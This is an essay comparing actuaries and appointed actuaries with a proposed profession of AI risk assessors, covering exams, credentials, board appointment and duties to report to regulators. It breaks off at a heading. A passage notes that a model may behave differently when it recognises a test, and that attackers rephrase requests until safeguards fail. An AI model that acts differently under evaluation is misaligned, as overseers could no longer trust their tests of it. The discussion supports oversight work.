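# Actuaries and appointed actuaries as a model for AI risk assessors

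## What actuaries do and what an AI risk assessor would have to do

An actuary is a professional, usually qualified by examination, who estimates the likelihood and cost of uncertain future events, mostly for insurers and pension funds. The profession is small. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Actuaries*, counted about 33,600 jobs in the United States in 2024, 78% of them in finance and insurance, and the International Actuarial Association, in *Actuaries and the IAA*, says it represents more than 60,000 actuaries worldwide. Actuaries' estimates carry legal weight because in many countries an insurer must appoint a named actuary who has duties to the board and the regulator. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such profession. Some people fear that these models could contribute to an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or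 very large damage in which an AI model plays a material part. An AI risk assessor would estimate that risk and sign for the estimate, and the actuary is one possible pattern for the job.

A car insurer may not know how much it owes for an accident until years later. For example, a customer hits a cyclist in November, the cyclist's lawyer writes in March, the doctors disagree about the injury, and a court sets the sum four years later. The insurer must still state what it owes in its accounts for 31 December. The amount it sets aside for such claims is its reserve.

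Suppose that by 31 December customers have reported 500 of the year's accidents to an insurer, which has settled 300 and has 200 still open. In each of the last few years, about 50 more claims arrived after the year had ended, so the actuary allows for 250. If slow claims like these have recently cost £4,000 each, the insurer owes roughly £1 million. The actuary then has the harder task of judging whether the past is still a fair guide. If courts have begun to award a quarter more, the same 250 claims will cost £1.25 million.

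The reserve for unpaid claims, which is an estimate, is the largest debt on most property and liability insurers' balance sheets "by a wide margin", according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *An Overview for P/C Insurers' Audit Committees* (2020). The Academy lists reasons why insurers have had to raise their reserves, including court rulings, medical costs, mass lawsuits such as those over opioids, and expansion into kinds of business where the company had no experience. Managers decide which figure goes into the accounts, and the actuary signs an actuarial opinion on whether that figure is reasonable.

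In this example the cyclist is already hurt, and only the payments are still to come. *Property/Casualty Unpaid Claim Estimates* (2007), a professional standard for American actuaries from the Actuarial Standards Board, defines the estimate as one of future payments on "claims due to past events". Actuaries also set premiums, which requires them to estimate accidents that haven't happened yet. That is much closer to what an AI risk assessor would face.

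### From life tables to a profession

Actuarial work began with the study of deaths. In 1662 John Graunt, a London draper, showed that deaths in a large group follow a pattern even though nobody can say when one member will die. The astronomer Edmond Halley turned the idea into a life table, which lists how many people out of a starting group survive to each age, and in 1693 published a way to price annuities from it. Businesses were slow to adopt his method, according to *The History of Actuarial Science* (The Actuary Magazine, 2024). One early adopter was the mathematician James Dodson, whom a life insurer, the Amicable Society, had turned away for being over 45. In 1756 Dodson calculated a scale of life insurance premiums for a proposed company. According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, he used London's published death records for 1728 to 1750.

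Dodson died the next year, and the company opened in 1762 as the Society for Equitable Assurances on Lives and Survivorships. Its founding deed gave the chief official the title of Actuary, the first known use of the word by a business. *The Professional Name of Actuary* (Ogborn, 1956) uses the deed to show that the duties were those of a clerk, who had to attend the office daily, keep the books in a neat hand and enter up the minutes. The first four Actuaries do not seem to have had the mathematics for the society's actuarial problems, and it took outside advice. William Morgan, who became Actuary in 1775 and stayed for 55 years, was the first who could do the calculations, and Ogborn credits him with more or less creating the profession.

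Parliament gave actuaries a legal role before anyone had defined who counted as one. Friendly societies, the mutual clubs whose members paid in against sickness and old age, often had no sound basis for their rates. A bill of 1818 would have sent their tables to a Treasury-appointed committee of five, including at least two professionals. Parliament dropped the committee, and under the Act of 1819 local magistrates could approve a society's tables once two "professional actuaries or persons skilled in calculation" had approved them. Nobody defined either group. In 1825 a parliamentary committee found that magistrates had been accepting the signatures of "petty schoolmasters and accountants" whose opinion on sickness and length of life was worthless. The committee collected and published statistics in the hope of better tables, but did not try to define an actuary. Parliament dropped the approval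 requirement in 1829 and restored it only in 1846, when, Ogborn observes, the title had become better established.

The professional bodies came later. Actuaries from across Britain founded the Institute of Actuaries, now part of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), on 8 July 1848 (*IFoA celebrates its 175th anniversary*, 2023). The first Fellows were elected, but from 1850 candidates had to pass a series of examinations (IFoA, *Happy birthday to us*). The law had thus first required an actuary's signature a generation before any examination could show who was qualified to give one. In the United States, an attempt to form a society failed in 1859, apparently because of mistrust and secrecy among prospective members, according to The Actuary Magazine. The Actuarial Society of America started thirty years later with 38 members and adopted examinations in 1896.

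### Odds, losses and two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the arithmetic starts from a yearly probability. If a house has a 1-in-500 chance of burning down in any given year and would cost £200,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost, or £400 a year. The owner loses nothing in almost every year and £200,000 in a year with a fire, so the £400 is useful only as an average over many houses or many years. An insurer that covers 10,000 such houses should expect 20 fires and £4 million in claims a year, which it can cover by charging each owner £400 plus something for expenses.

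Two risks can have the same expected loss but very different consequences. A 1-in-10 chance of losing £1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £100 million both have an expected loss of £100. Most companies could absorb the first loss, but many would not survive the second. People who deal with disasters therefore also ask how large a loss corresponds to a given small probability. They often express that probability as a return period, which is one divided by the yearly probability. A 200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in a year.

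Terms such as "100-year flood" are easy to misunderstand. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Floods* that this means a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year. If one came last year, the chance this year is still 1%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, over thirty years and about 63% over a century. Hydrologists can make the estimate from ten years of records, though they have more confidence with thirty. They revise it after a huge flood, or when people dam the river or build over its basin, because the earlier records then describe different conditions.

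An insurer's forecast for next year can be wrong for two different reasons. The first is chance variation, which the Actuarial Standards Board calls process risk. In the example of the 10,000 houses, even if the estimate of 1 in 500 is exactly right, there will rarely be exactly 20 fires. In all but a few years in a hundred, the number will be between 11 and 29, which is within about 45% of the expected 20. The insurer can reduce this variation, relative to the expected number of fires, by selling more policies. With 100,000 houses it should expect 200 fires, and the number will usually be within about 14% of that.

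But if a new type of wiring has made the true odds 1 in 250, the insurer will see about 400 fires among its 100,000 houses, having charged for only 200. Selling more policies at the old price increases the loss. The Board calls not knowing the true odds parameter risk, and it separately lists model risk, the danger that the whole method does not fit the problem. Selling more policies reduces neither risk, so the insurer needs evidence about the wiring.

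### The assessor's job

An AI risk assessor would have to estimate how likely a developer's models are to contribute to a catastrophe, say how uncertain that estimate is, and judge whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient. The assessor could begin by breaking a feared event into steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance in a given year that a capable group tries to use a developer's model to build a weapon of mass killing. The group has a 25% chance of getting past the safeguards and, if it does, there is a 20% chance that the model's help turns a failed attempt into a successful one. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance a year, or a return period of 1,000 years. Better safeguards that halved the group's chance of getting past them would also halve the overall probability.

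Nobody knows much about any of these steps. If each of the three numbers could be three times too low or three times too high, the yearly probability could be anything from about 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000. Reporting only "1 in 1,000" would hide that uncertainty. It would also leave out information the developer could use, since testing might narrow a range that is wide because of ignorance. If the assessor can say which step contributes most of the uncertainty, the developer will know what to test next.

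An AI risk assessor can learn less from past losses than a car insurer can. The public has used chatbots built on large language models since late 2022 without an AI catastrophe, but even if the probability of one were 10% a year, four years would pass without one about two times in three. The models have also changed so much in that time that the record is a poor guide to current risk, like river data from before a dam was built.

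The Actuarial Standards Board accepts that an actuary's central estimate of unpaid claims may leave out conceivable extreme events if nobody can reliably work out how much they add to the expected value. An AI risk assessor can't leave them out, because assessing them is the whole job. Insurers can also compare old estimates with what they eventually paid, and the American Academy of Actuaries suggests that directors ask for this history in case it shows a bias. But if an AI risk assessor puts the chance of an extreme event at 0.1% and a year passes without one, that is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right.

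Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on how much risk is tolerable. An assessor can estimate that a safeguard cuts a yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the public and its governments should decide whether 0.1% is low enough. Until they do, the assessor or the developer will decide what counts as sufficient. An insurer whose reserve turns out too low can often put more money aside, but money can't make up for mass death, so a bad finding about an AI model would have to affect whether the developer trains or releases it at all.

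People already do parts of this job. Developers' own safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, build the safeguards and judge whether they hold. Outside evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, also run tests, often with access that the developer grants. Some governments have institutes that do this work, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Like the schoolmasters of the 1820s, none of these people needs a licence. Ogborn held that a profession has a common technique, provision for training in it and some public recognition. AI risk assessment has part of a technique, in the tests that evaluators run, and growing recognition, but it has no agreed course of training that a regulator could use to decide whose signature to trust.

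Most proposals for strengthening AI risk assessment draw on accountancy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, is a plan for independent, expert auditors to assess safety and security practices at leading AI companies, with graded levels of assurance. An accounting auditor mainly checks statements a company has already made, while an actuary signs an estimate of future events. Which approach better suits the risk of an AI catastrophe?

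## Exams, experience and the right to sign

Most actuaries qualify by passing professional exams while working full-time. The exams alone don't entitle them to sign a statutory opinion, which an insurer must file with its regulator. In the United States, they also need several years of work reviewed by someone already qualified to sign, and they must keep studying every year after that.

### From the first exam to a fellowship

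In the United States, two bodies award the main actuarial credentials. The Society of Actuaries (SOA) grew up around life insurance, health insurance and pensions, and the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) around property and liability insurance, which includes car insurance. Both have two grades of membership, Associate and the higher grade of Fellow.

The student will probably begin with the SOA's probability exam, which also counts towards the CAS credential. According to the SOA's *May 2026 Examination Results* (2026), 1,952 people sat it that month and 44.7% passed. Many students take this exam and one in financial mathematics at university, and two passes are typically enough for an entry-level job, as the SOA's *Earning Actuarial Credentials* explains. The student then moves on to the CAS's own papers. These are the pass rates that CAS (2026) gives for the latest sitting of each:

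| CAS paper | Subject | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-I | Probability models, estimation, regression | 46.4% |
| MAS-II | Credibility, mixed models, statistical learning, time series | 49.9% |
| 5 | Basic pricing and estimation of unpaid claims | 38.3% |
| 6US | US insurance regulation and financial reporting | 36.4% |
| 7 | Advanced estimation of unpaid claims | 23.7% |
| 8 | Advanced pricing | 38.4% |
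| 9 | Financial risk and return | 55.0% |

Someone with an average chance of passing at every attempt would need about 18 attempts to pass these seven papers. This helps explain why qualifying takes so long, although real candidates' chances differ and some give up. The CAS's *Travel Time Report* put the 25th percentile, a faster-than-average candidate, at just under seven years from first exam to Fellowship. Candidates also complete a predictive analytics project, a course on professionalism and online courses that nearly everyone passes. After the autumn 2025 exams, the CAS announced 371 new Associates and 102 new Fellows.

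The pass rate for Exam 7 had been 57.1% three sittings earlier. When a rate falls that far, candidates suspect that the examiners have moved the pass mark. The CAS's *Post Exam Summary Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the examiners had reused some questions word for word from earlier sittings, and that fewer candidates reached the minimum standard on them. The examiners concluded that the candidates had done worse and the standard had not changed. Before its probability exam, the SOA measures the difficulty of each question and sets the pass mark. A regulator can therefore treat a pass from one year much like a pass from another.

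A student more interested in life insurance would stay with the SOA. Candidates become Associates by completing exams, online modules, take-home assessments and an ethics seminar. Those pursuing Fellowship used to follow a fixed specialist track, but since autumn 2025 they have been able to combine courses from different fields, according to the SOA's *Fellow of the Society of Actuaries (FSA)*. The SOA lists 23 such courses. In its *November 2025 Examination Results* (2026), pass rates for the Fellowship exams ranged from 35.1% in asset and liability management to 66.1% in general insurance pricing and reserving. The SOA says that Fellowship generally takes six to ten years.

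In Britain, the IFoA's *Qualification Handbook 2025 / 2026* (2025) requires ten subjects for an Associate and 13 for a Fellow. The ten include statistics, actuarial mathematics, economics, finance, modelling and written communication. Another of the ten, business management, has no exam and consists of a simulated business game and an assignment. A Fellow also takes two specialist subjects and one at advanced level, in fields such as life insurance, pensions or general insurance. Graduates of accredited degree courses can skip some papers.

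The IFoA's *Curriculum* recommends study hours for each subject, from 60 for written communication to 400 for actuarial practice. A full route to Fellowship takes about 2,560 hours, or five years at ten hours a week. An old American rule of thumb is 100 hours of study for each hour of exam, or 400 hours for a four-hour paper, according to the careers site Be Actuary's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ’s) on Actuarial Exams*. An independent count, *Time to qualify as an IFoA actuary*, compared the IFoA's published lists of new members with their online career profiles and found a median of 5.5 years to qualify as an Associate. The IFoA admitted 865 new Fellows in its latest year, according to its *Qualify and learn*.

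### From a credential to a signature

A quick candidate can qualify with very little work experience. *A Unique Fellowship Experience*, in The Actuary, profiles a man named Tang who became an SOA Fellow less than two years after his first SOA exam. The IFoA would have made him wait, because it requires 36 months of recorded work experience for Fellowship and 24 for Associateship. In the United States, experience is mainly checked when an actuary wants to sign something.

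The American Academy of Actuaries' *Qualification Standards for Actuaries Issuing Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2021) cover work ranging from pension calculations to expert testimony. For most opinions, an actuary needs a recognised credential, three years of responsible actuarial work, knowledge of the relevant American law, and either education or reviewed experience in the subject of the opinion. The Academy requires more for the opinions that life, health, and property and casualty insurers file with their annual statements.

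The student in Ohio would need the property and casualty version, which requires exams, or equivalent learning, in policy coverage and underwriting, the principles of pricing, insurance accounting, reserves, and reinsurance. The student would also need at least three years of relevant work, reviewed by an actuary who was qualified at the time to sign the same kind of opinion. Exam questions supply the data, and the methods come from set texts. At work, the student may discover that the claims department changed how it records injuries halfway through the year and that a manager wants a lower number, problems the reviewer has seen before.

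Once qualified, an actuary must complete 30 hours of continuing education a year, including at least three on professionalism and one on bias in data, models or judgement. Anyone signing an insurer's annual opinion must spend at least 15 of the 30 hours on the five topics or their equivalents, including six with outside professionals. An actuary who completes only 27 hours one year can't sign in the next until the missing three are done. There is no test at the end, however. Reading at home counts, and the actuary's own notes are acceptable evidence.

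The Academy's rules are also looser than the exam route suggests in two other ways. An actuary can replace the exams on the five topics with work or self-study if a qualified colleague signs a statement that the actuary has the required knowledge. In the Academy's sample statement, the colleague takes no responsibility for the quality of the actuary's work. An actuary who has met the education requirement in an area never has to meet it again, even if the Academy later raises it.

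Under the American Academy of Actuaries' revised *Membership Requirements*, in force since 1 January 2026, new members need an actuarial credential that the Academy recognises and three years of responsible experience, at least one of them in the United States. They must also satisfy a "Competency Framework" covering core actuarial skills, American law and practice, and professional conduct. The Academy's *Steps to Take to Apply for Academy Membership* tells applicants to show how their education, exams and work match each competency. These rules matter a good deal to actuaries who qualified abroad, because Academy membership is one way to become eligible to sign American actuarial opinions.

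### How the law uses the credential

Hong Kong's legislation requires life insurers to appoint an actuary and names the fellowships that qualify, including those of the British, American and Australian bodies. The regulator has little to decide if the candidate holds one of them, but the law depends on those bodies to maintain the standard of their exams.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their rules, sets out who may sign a property and casualty opinion. In a 2026 draft, the NAIC accepts a CAS Fellow who has passed Exam 6US, a CAS Associate who has passed Exams 6US and 7, and an SOA Fellow who has completed four named courses in general insurance. The student in Ohio could therefore stop at Associateship without sitting Exams 8 and 9. The signatory must also meet the Academy's standards and belong to a body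 that enforces its code of conduct. *Utah Admin. Code 590-264-3* defines a qualified actuary partly by reference to the NAIC's instructions, so the state doesn't need its own list.

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires every insurer to have an actuarial function but doesn't require the people who carry it out to hold a professional title. Under Article 48, they must know enough actuarial and financial mathematics for the risks the insurer runs and be able to demonstrate relevant experience. The insurer picks the person responsible and must give its supervisor the information needed to judge whether that person is fit for the job.

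No professional body awards a fellowship in AI risk assessment, so a government that wanted assessors now could not copy Hong Kong's rules, though it could copy the EU's. The weakness of the EU's rules is that the developer would be the first to judge its own candidate's competence, and the supervisor would need considerable expertise to disagree. A supervisor could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons for accepting or refusing candidates. After a few years, those reasons might form something like the American list, with conditions drawn from several professions.

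### What an AI risk assessor would have to study

Some of the existing exam papers would serve an AI risk assessor well. Probability and statistics are obvious choices, as is credibility theory, which concerns how much weight to give a small body of data when broader but less relevant experience is also available. The IFoA's modelling paper requires candidates to document a model and explain its results to other actuaries, and its communication paper requires them to explain a technical matter to a non-specialist. The SOA has a fellowship course called Model Development and Governance, according to its *Exam Results* page, and the IFoA has one on managing risk across a whole organisation.

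On the IFoA's route, the two statistics subjects, the three practical subjects and the one on organisational risk make up about 1,230 of the 2,560 recommended hours. An AI risk assessor would need fewer than that, since some of the actuarial practice paper would not be relevant. An assessor would have little use for Exam 6US, and Exam 7 mostly covers methods that need a history of claims.

The gaps are more serious. An assessor has to know how to evaluate a model, including how to judge whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. An assessor also needs to understand security, because someone who steals a copy of a model can remove the developer's safeguards, and enough biology to tell whether a model's advice on a pathogen would save an attacker months or merely repeats a textbook. CAS candidates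 learn some machine learning, but mostly methods for finding patterns in insurance data, which don't cover how a developer trains a large language model or what further training might change. The Actuaries Institute, the Australian body, has scheduled an exam for October 2027 called "Professionalism, Communication and AI in Practice", but the title suggests it concerns the use of AI at work.

Few people could master all of this. The Academy's standards partly address the problem by letting two actuaries sign an opinion together if their combined education and experience cover the subject. A virologist, a security specialist and a statistician might do the same for an AI model, but someone would still have to take responsibility for how their estimates combine. For instance, a group skilled enough to get past a model's safeguards may also need less of the model's help, so the security specialist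 and the virologist can't work out their numbers separately and leave the statistician to multiply them.

The Academy also lets a qualified actuary enter an "emerging or nontraditional" field through continuing education, without a new exam or a period of reviewed work, though the profession's code still forbids actuaries to take on work they aren't qualified for. The continuing education route may be a sensible way to let actuaries try new kinds of insurance, but it is far too little preparation for signing an estimate of the chance of mass death. AI risk assessors would need to meet something closer to the special requirements for insurers' annual opinions.

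### Would an exam help?

The best reason for an exam is that people would come to this job from very different backgrounds. Someone with ten years in biosecurity may never have worked with very small annual probabilities. A machine learning engineer may be good at probability but have no practice in telling a board how little evidence supports an estimate. An exam would set the same minimum standard for all of them, which a regulator could rely on without interviewing every signatory.

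A credential can also discourage assessors from signing an indefensible estimate to please one developer, because they could lose the right to sign for any developer. This penalty requires a register and a disciplinary body, but not an exam. Without an exam, the regulator would need another way to decide whom to admit to the register.

An exam might certify people in methods that evaluators have already abandoned. The IFoA reviews its subjects every year and publishes each syllabus in April for the following year's exams. If examiners added a new testing method to the syllabus in April 2026, candidates would first face questions on it in April 2027 and get their results that July. By then, developers would have replaced their leading models several times.

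Changing who may sign can take years. The SOA started its general insurance track in about 2012, and the NAIC accepted it for property and casualty opinions in 2019, according to The Actuary's *The SOA GI Track Updates* (2020). The Academy then began revising its qualification standards, last changed in 2008. It consulted on drafts in 2020 and 2021, received 188 letters in all, and applied the new rules to opinions from January 2023.

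Part of the answer is to test lasting knowledge separately from knowledge that goes out of date. Candidates could sit one exam on skills that will still apply in 2030, such as using conditional probability and asking who chose the data, and keep the pass for life. They would also need to pass a short test on current models, safeguards and testing methods every six or twelve months, and an assessor who failed it would stop signing until they passed. This would be stricter than the actuaries' system, in which 30 hours of reading and seminars are enough to keep education completed 20 years ago valid.

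Frequent new tests, though, would make it difficult to tell whether a paper was too hard. The CAS could defend its Exam 7 results because hundreds of people had answered some of the same questions at different sittings. Questions about this year's AI models would go out of date before examiners could reuse them, and there might be very few candidates. An exam can be run with few candidates, as the SOA did in November 2025, when 16 people sat its paper on model development and governance and seven passed. But in a group that small, one person's result moves the pass rate by six percentage points, so examiners have little besides their own judgement for assessing the paper's difficulty.

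It isn't clear who those examiners would be. The companies that make frontier models employ many of the people who could write a good question about evaluating them. Government institutes and independent evaluators could supply some examiners, but this would take them away from testing. The shortage is much less severe for the lasting part of the exam, which plenty of statisticians and actuaries could set and mark.

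A harder objection to an AI risk exam is that nobody knows the right answers. Examiners can check an estimate of unpaid claims against a method in a set text, but experts disagree about how to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Yet CAS markers give credit for more than the final number. They tell candidates to state their assumptions and explain their judgements, and they give credit for later steps that are correct apart from an earlier mistake. Examiners could mark an AI exam in the same way.

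An examiner might tell candidates that a developer's model refused all 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, and ask what this shows. If the requests were independent and a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A good candidate would calculate this limit and then explain why it is too favourable to the developer. Attackers keep rephrasing a request until something works, so the 1,000 requests are probably not a fair sample. Examiners could tell better answers from worse ones even though nobody knows the true risk.

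An exam along these lines would keep out people who can't reason about this kind of evidence. Those who pass would still have to show, in reviewed work, that they can soundly assess a developer's model. The actuaries' three-year experience requirement avoids the exam's main weaknesses, because the material at work is always current and the reviewer doesn't need an answer key.

 The difficulty is that a reviewer must already be qualified, and at the start nobody would be.

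The Institute of Actuaries solved the same problem by electing its first Fellows and examining their successors. For AI, a regulator could approve the first assessors one at a time, as the NAIC's draft lets an Academy committee approve an actuary who is not on the list for particular lines of business. Each approval could cover a single kind of risk, such as help with biological weapons, and be extended to another once the assessor had done enough reviewed work on it.

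## The appointed actuary's position and duty to tell the regulator

A manager who wants a smaller reserve can pressure even a highly qualified actuary. Insurance law is meant to make that pressure less effective. The board, rather than the manager, chooses the actuary, and the regulator finds out if the board later removes them. In some countries the actuary must also report problems to the regulator when the company won't act on them.

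*The Regulatory Role of the Actuary* (Daykin, 1999) says that this arrangement began in Britain for life insurers in 1974 and that several countries adapted it. Under the Insurance Companies Act 1982, a life insurer had to appoint an actuary within a month of starting business and send the government the person's name and qualifications within 14 days. When an appointment ended, the company had 14 days to report it, but had to give only the actuary's name, not the reason for the departure.

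The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, ended the appointed actuary role for life insurers in 2004, after the near-collapse of Equitable Life, the society that had employed the first Actuary. Boards took over responsibility for the reserves, with actuaries advising them. A British insurer now has a Chief Actuary. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, defines the job in *Chief Actuary* (2018) as responsibility for the firm's actuarial function. Under the PRA Rulebook, a firm without enough actuarial skill of its own must appoint an external actuary. A firm that sells with-profits policies, whose bonuses depend partly on the insurer's discretion, must also appoint a With-Profits Actuary to advise on how it uses that discretion.

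### Who chooses the actuary

In the United States, the insurer's board of directors must appoint the actuary. Under the NAIC's 2025 instructions, reprinted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Loss Reserve Law Manual* (2025), the actuary gives the board evidence of education and relevant experience, and the board records its review. The company then has five business days to tell its home state's insurance commissioner the actuary's name, who made the appointment and when, according to the NAIC's *Actuarial Opinion*, a draft of the 2026 instructions. A candidate who meets the NAIC's definition of a qualified actuary doesn't need the commissioner's approval.

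Canadian insurers also choose their own actuary and notify the federal regulator, the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. But the Government of Canada's *Insurance Companies Act* (1991) bars the chief executive and the chief operating officer from the post unless the Superintendent gives written permission, which lasts six months at most. A chief financial officer can hold it for longer, but only if the audit committee first states in writing that the person will do both jobs adequately and the actuarial one independently, and the Superintendent agrees.

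The bar on chief executives makes sense because the Act requires the actuary to send warnings about the company's finances to the chief executive, and someone who held both jobs would be both sender and recipient. The exception for finance chiefs is harder to defend, since the finance chief is the other officer who receives those warnings.

OSFI's *Appointed Actuary* (2023), a guideline from the Superintendent's office, adds experience criteria. The actuary should have worked in Canada for at least three of the last six years, and spent at least one of those years valuing liabilities and testing the financial condition of a similar insurer. An adverse finding by the profession's disciplinary tribunal will normally count against a candidate. The Superintendent can remove an actuary who proves unsuitable.

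In Britain, neither an external actuary nor a With-Profits Actuary may be the firm's chief executive or do another job for it that creates a significant conflict of interest. A With-Profits Actuary also may not sit on the board. If either post stays empty for 28 days, the PRA may appoint someone, whom the firm must pay. In Australia, the insurance regulator APRA's *CPS 320 Actuarial and Related Matters* (2026) bars an insurance group's chief executive, directors and auditor from serving as its actuary. In the United States, the NAIC instructions contain no such bar. The actuary instead states on a form sent to the regulator whether they are an employee (E) or a consultant (C).

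In the United States, a very small insurer, with less than $1 million in yearly premiums and less than $1 million in reserves, can file an officer's sworn statement instead of an actuary's opinion. A lawmaker writing a similar exemption for AI developers would need a measure other than revenue, because a company that earns little could still release a dangerous model.

### Access to information and to the board

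Canadian law requires a company's current and former directors, officers, employees and representatives to give the actuary access to the records and explanations the actuary considers necessary, if they reasonably can. Nobody can sue an employee for giving the actuary information in good faith, which matters if the employee's manager wants it withheld.

APRA requires an Australian insurer to give its actuary whatever the actuary reasonably believes is necessary, along with any relevant information the insurer has received from APRA. The insurer must also give the actuary access to its committees, auditors and senior managers. The board must approve a written plan that sets out which decisions need actuarial advice and when the board has to consider that advice. Before approving the plan, the board must hear the actuary's advice on it. If the plan isn't working, the actuary must say so in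 a yearly report on the insurer's financial condition, which the insurer sends to APRA.

Besides reserves, that report covers prices, investments, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) and whether the company has enough capital. The actuary must recommend a remedy wherever the outlook is bad. The board must receive the report early enough to use it in preparing the annual accounts for the regulator.

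American and Canadian actuaries must also report to the board or one of its committees at least once a year. In the United States, the minutes must record whether the actuary did so in person, by video or on paper. The NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2024), an exposure draft, strongly encourages a meeting in person. The balance sheet shows only one reserve figure, so the directors need to hear how far the true cost might differ from it.

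### What happens when the actuary leaves

Insurers in Britain, Canada and the United States can dismiss their actuaries, but they must tell the regulator. An American insurer whose board replaces its actuary must notify the commissioner within five business days. It then has ten business days to send the commissioner a letter describing any disagreements it had with the actuary in the previous 24 months over the content of the opinion, including disputes about data, methods or wording. Within the same ten days, it must ask the former actuary to comment on the letter. The actuary has ten business days to reply, and the insurer must forward the reply to the commissioner.

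The letter must cover even disagreements that the company resolved to the actuary's satisfaction. Otherwise the commissioner might never hear about an actuary who argued for a higher reserve, gave way and later lost the job. Under the NAIC's guidance, however, regulators want to hear about material differences between the actuary's final estimate and the insurer's reserve, and don't expect a report of routine discussions about drafts. So the letter might leave out that a manager persuaded the actuary to lower an estimate before it was final.

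In Canada, a departing actuary must write to the directors and the Superintendent, explaining why they resigned or why they think the directors dismissed them. Before accepting the job, the next actuary must ask for this statement and either receive it or wait 15 days without a reply. An appointment that breaks this rule is void. So a company can't easily replace an actuary over a disagreement without the successor learning about it.

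Britain also requires a departing actuary to write to the regulator. *Part XXII* of the Financial Services and Markets Act, on *Auditors and Actuaries*, applies to actuaries who resign early, are removed or are not reappointed. They must tell the regulator without delay about anything connected with their departure that it ought to know, or state that there is no such matter. An actuary who wants to withhold something therefore has to state in writing that there is nothing to report, which is uncomfortable. The firm must also give its own reasons for the vacancy, which firms did not have to do under the 1982 Act.

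These rules discourage a board from dismissing its actuary but don't prevent it. The board might still choose to answer the regulator's questions rather than accept the actuary's estimate.

### The duty to tell the regulator

An actuary may find a serious problem while still in the job. The four countries have different rules on when the regulator must hear about it:

| Country | What triggers a report | Who reports | Time limit |
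|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The actuary reasonably believes that a breach or one of three other problems may exist | Actuary | None stated |
| Canada | The company isn't taking suitable action on a serious financial problem | Actuary | "Forthwith" |
| United States | A signed opinion may rest on wrong data, and the company doesn't help to correct it | Actuary | After ten business days |
| Australia | The insurer rejects the actuary's advice on its liabilities in a material respect | Insurer | Ten business days, or the date its annual accounts are due |

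Under section 342 of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an actuary does not breach confidentiality or any other duty merely by giving the regulator information or an opinion, whether or not the regulator asked for it. This protection applies only if the actuary acts in good faith and reasonably believes that the material is relevant to the regulator's work. The Act also lets the Treasury make such disclosure a duty.

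The Treasury set out when an actuary must report to the regulator in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Actuaries) Regulations 2003*. An actuary who reasonably believes that the firm has broken, or may have broken, a legal requirement must report it if the breach may matter to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers. The actuary must also report information that they reasonably believe may matter in deciding whether the firm still meets the basic conditions for its licence. For long-term insurance, such as life policies, the actuary must report a significant risk that the fund behind the policies will not cover what the insurer owes, or that the firm will fail to take reasonable account of policyholders' interests, for instance in the way it sets bonuses or charges.

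The word "may" makes the British threshold low. An actuary must report if there are reasonable grounds for thinking the firm may have broken a rule, even without proof. The duty also covers former actuaries, and actuaries who learned of the problem while working for a closely linked company. Actuaries don't have to raise the matter with the insurer first. Section 342 requires simultaneous notice to management only when the firm is a bank or an investment firm, with exceptions.

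It is less clear which actuaries the regulations bind today. They apply to those whom a firm appoints under the regulator's rules on actuaries or under another statute. That fits external actuaries and With-Profits Actuaries, but an employed Chief Actuary holds the post under a different part of the PRA's rules. As a senior manager, the Chief Actuary must in any case disclose whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to know, but that duty is much vaguer than the regulations' four listed triggers. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has withdrawn *APS L2* (2014), its separate standard for members considering a report under the 2003 regulations.

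In Canada, an actuary who finds something that seriously harms the company's financial condition and needs correcting must first report it in writing to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and immediately give the directors a copy. If the actuary then thinks the company isn't taking suitable action, the actuary must immediately send the report to the Superintendent and tell the directors.

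Telling managers before the regulator, as Canada requires, gives them a chance to correct the problem or show that the actuary has misunderstood it. It probably also makes them more willing to talk to the actuary, since an early conversation won't go straight to the regulator. But the Act sets no limit on how long the company may take. If a chief executive keeps promising to act next month, the actuary may not know when a slow response has become an unsuitable one.

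American regulators already receive the actuary's signed opinion every year. If the company's reserve is too low, the actuary must say so in the opinion and give the lowest amount that would be reasonable. A separate duty to report applies when an opinion turns out to rest on wrong facts. The NAIC's draft gives the actuary five business days to notify the board or its audit committee after concluding that the opinion would have been materially different with correct data. If the actuary can't yet determine the error's effect, the company has ten business days to provide the necessary corrections and support. After that, the actuary should notify the board and the commissioner even if the effect is still unknown. The rule does not apply merely because claims cost more than the actuary forecast.

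Australia's CPS 320 requires an insurer to tell the regulator, APRA, if it departs from the actuary's advice in a "material respect". For example, if the actuary values the insurer's liabilities at A$80 million and the insurer insists on A$65 million, the insurer has to tell APRA that it has rejected the advice. Under this rule, the actuary doesn't need to decide whether the disagreement is serious enough to bypass the directors and report it, though Australian law may impose other duties on the actuary. The weakness is that the insurer decides whether its departure from the advice is material.

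These laws mainly protect actuaries against lawsuits. In Canada, no one can win damages from an actuary for a good-faith warning or departure statement. The actuary's statements also have qualified privilege, which is a defence against a defamation claim unless the actuary acted with malice. The NAIC's draft protects good-faith statements made under its procedure for errors. None of these provisions guarantees that the actuary will keep the job.

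It is hard to know how often actuaries make such reports. The provisions don't require regulators to publish a count, and a count would be difficult to interpret. A low number could mean that the duty works well, since an actuary who tells a chief executive, "Fix this or I'll have to report it", may get the problem fixed and never write to the regulator. It could also mean that actuaries are too frightened to report.

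### Employee or outside consultant

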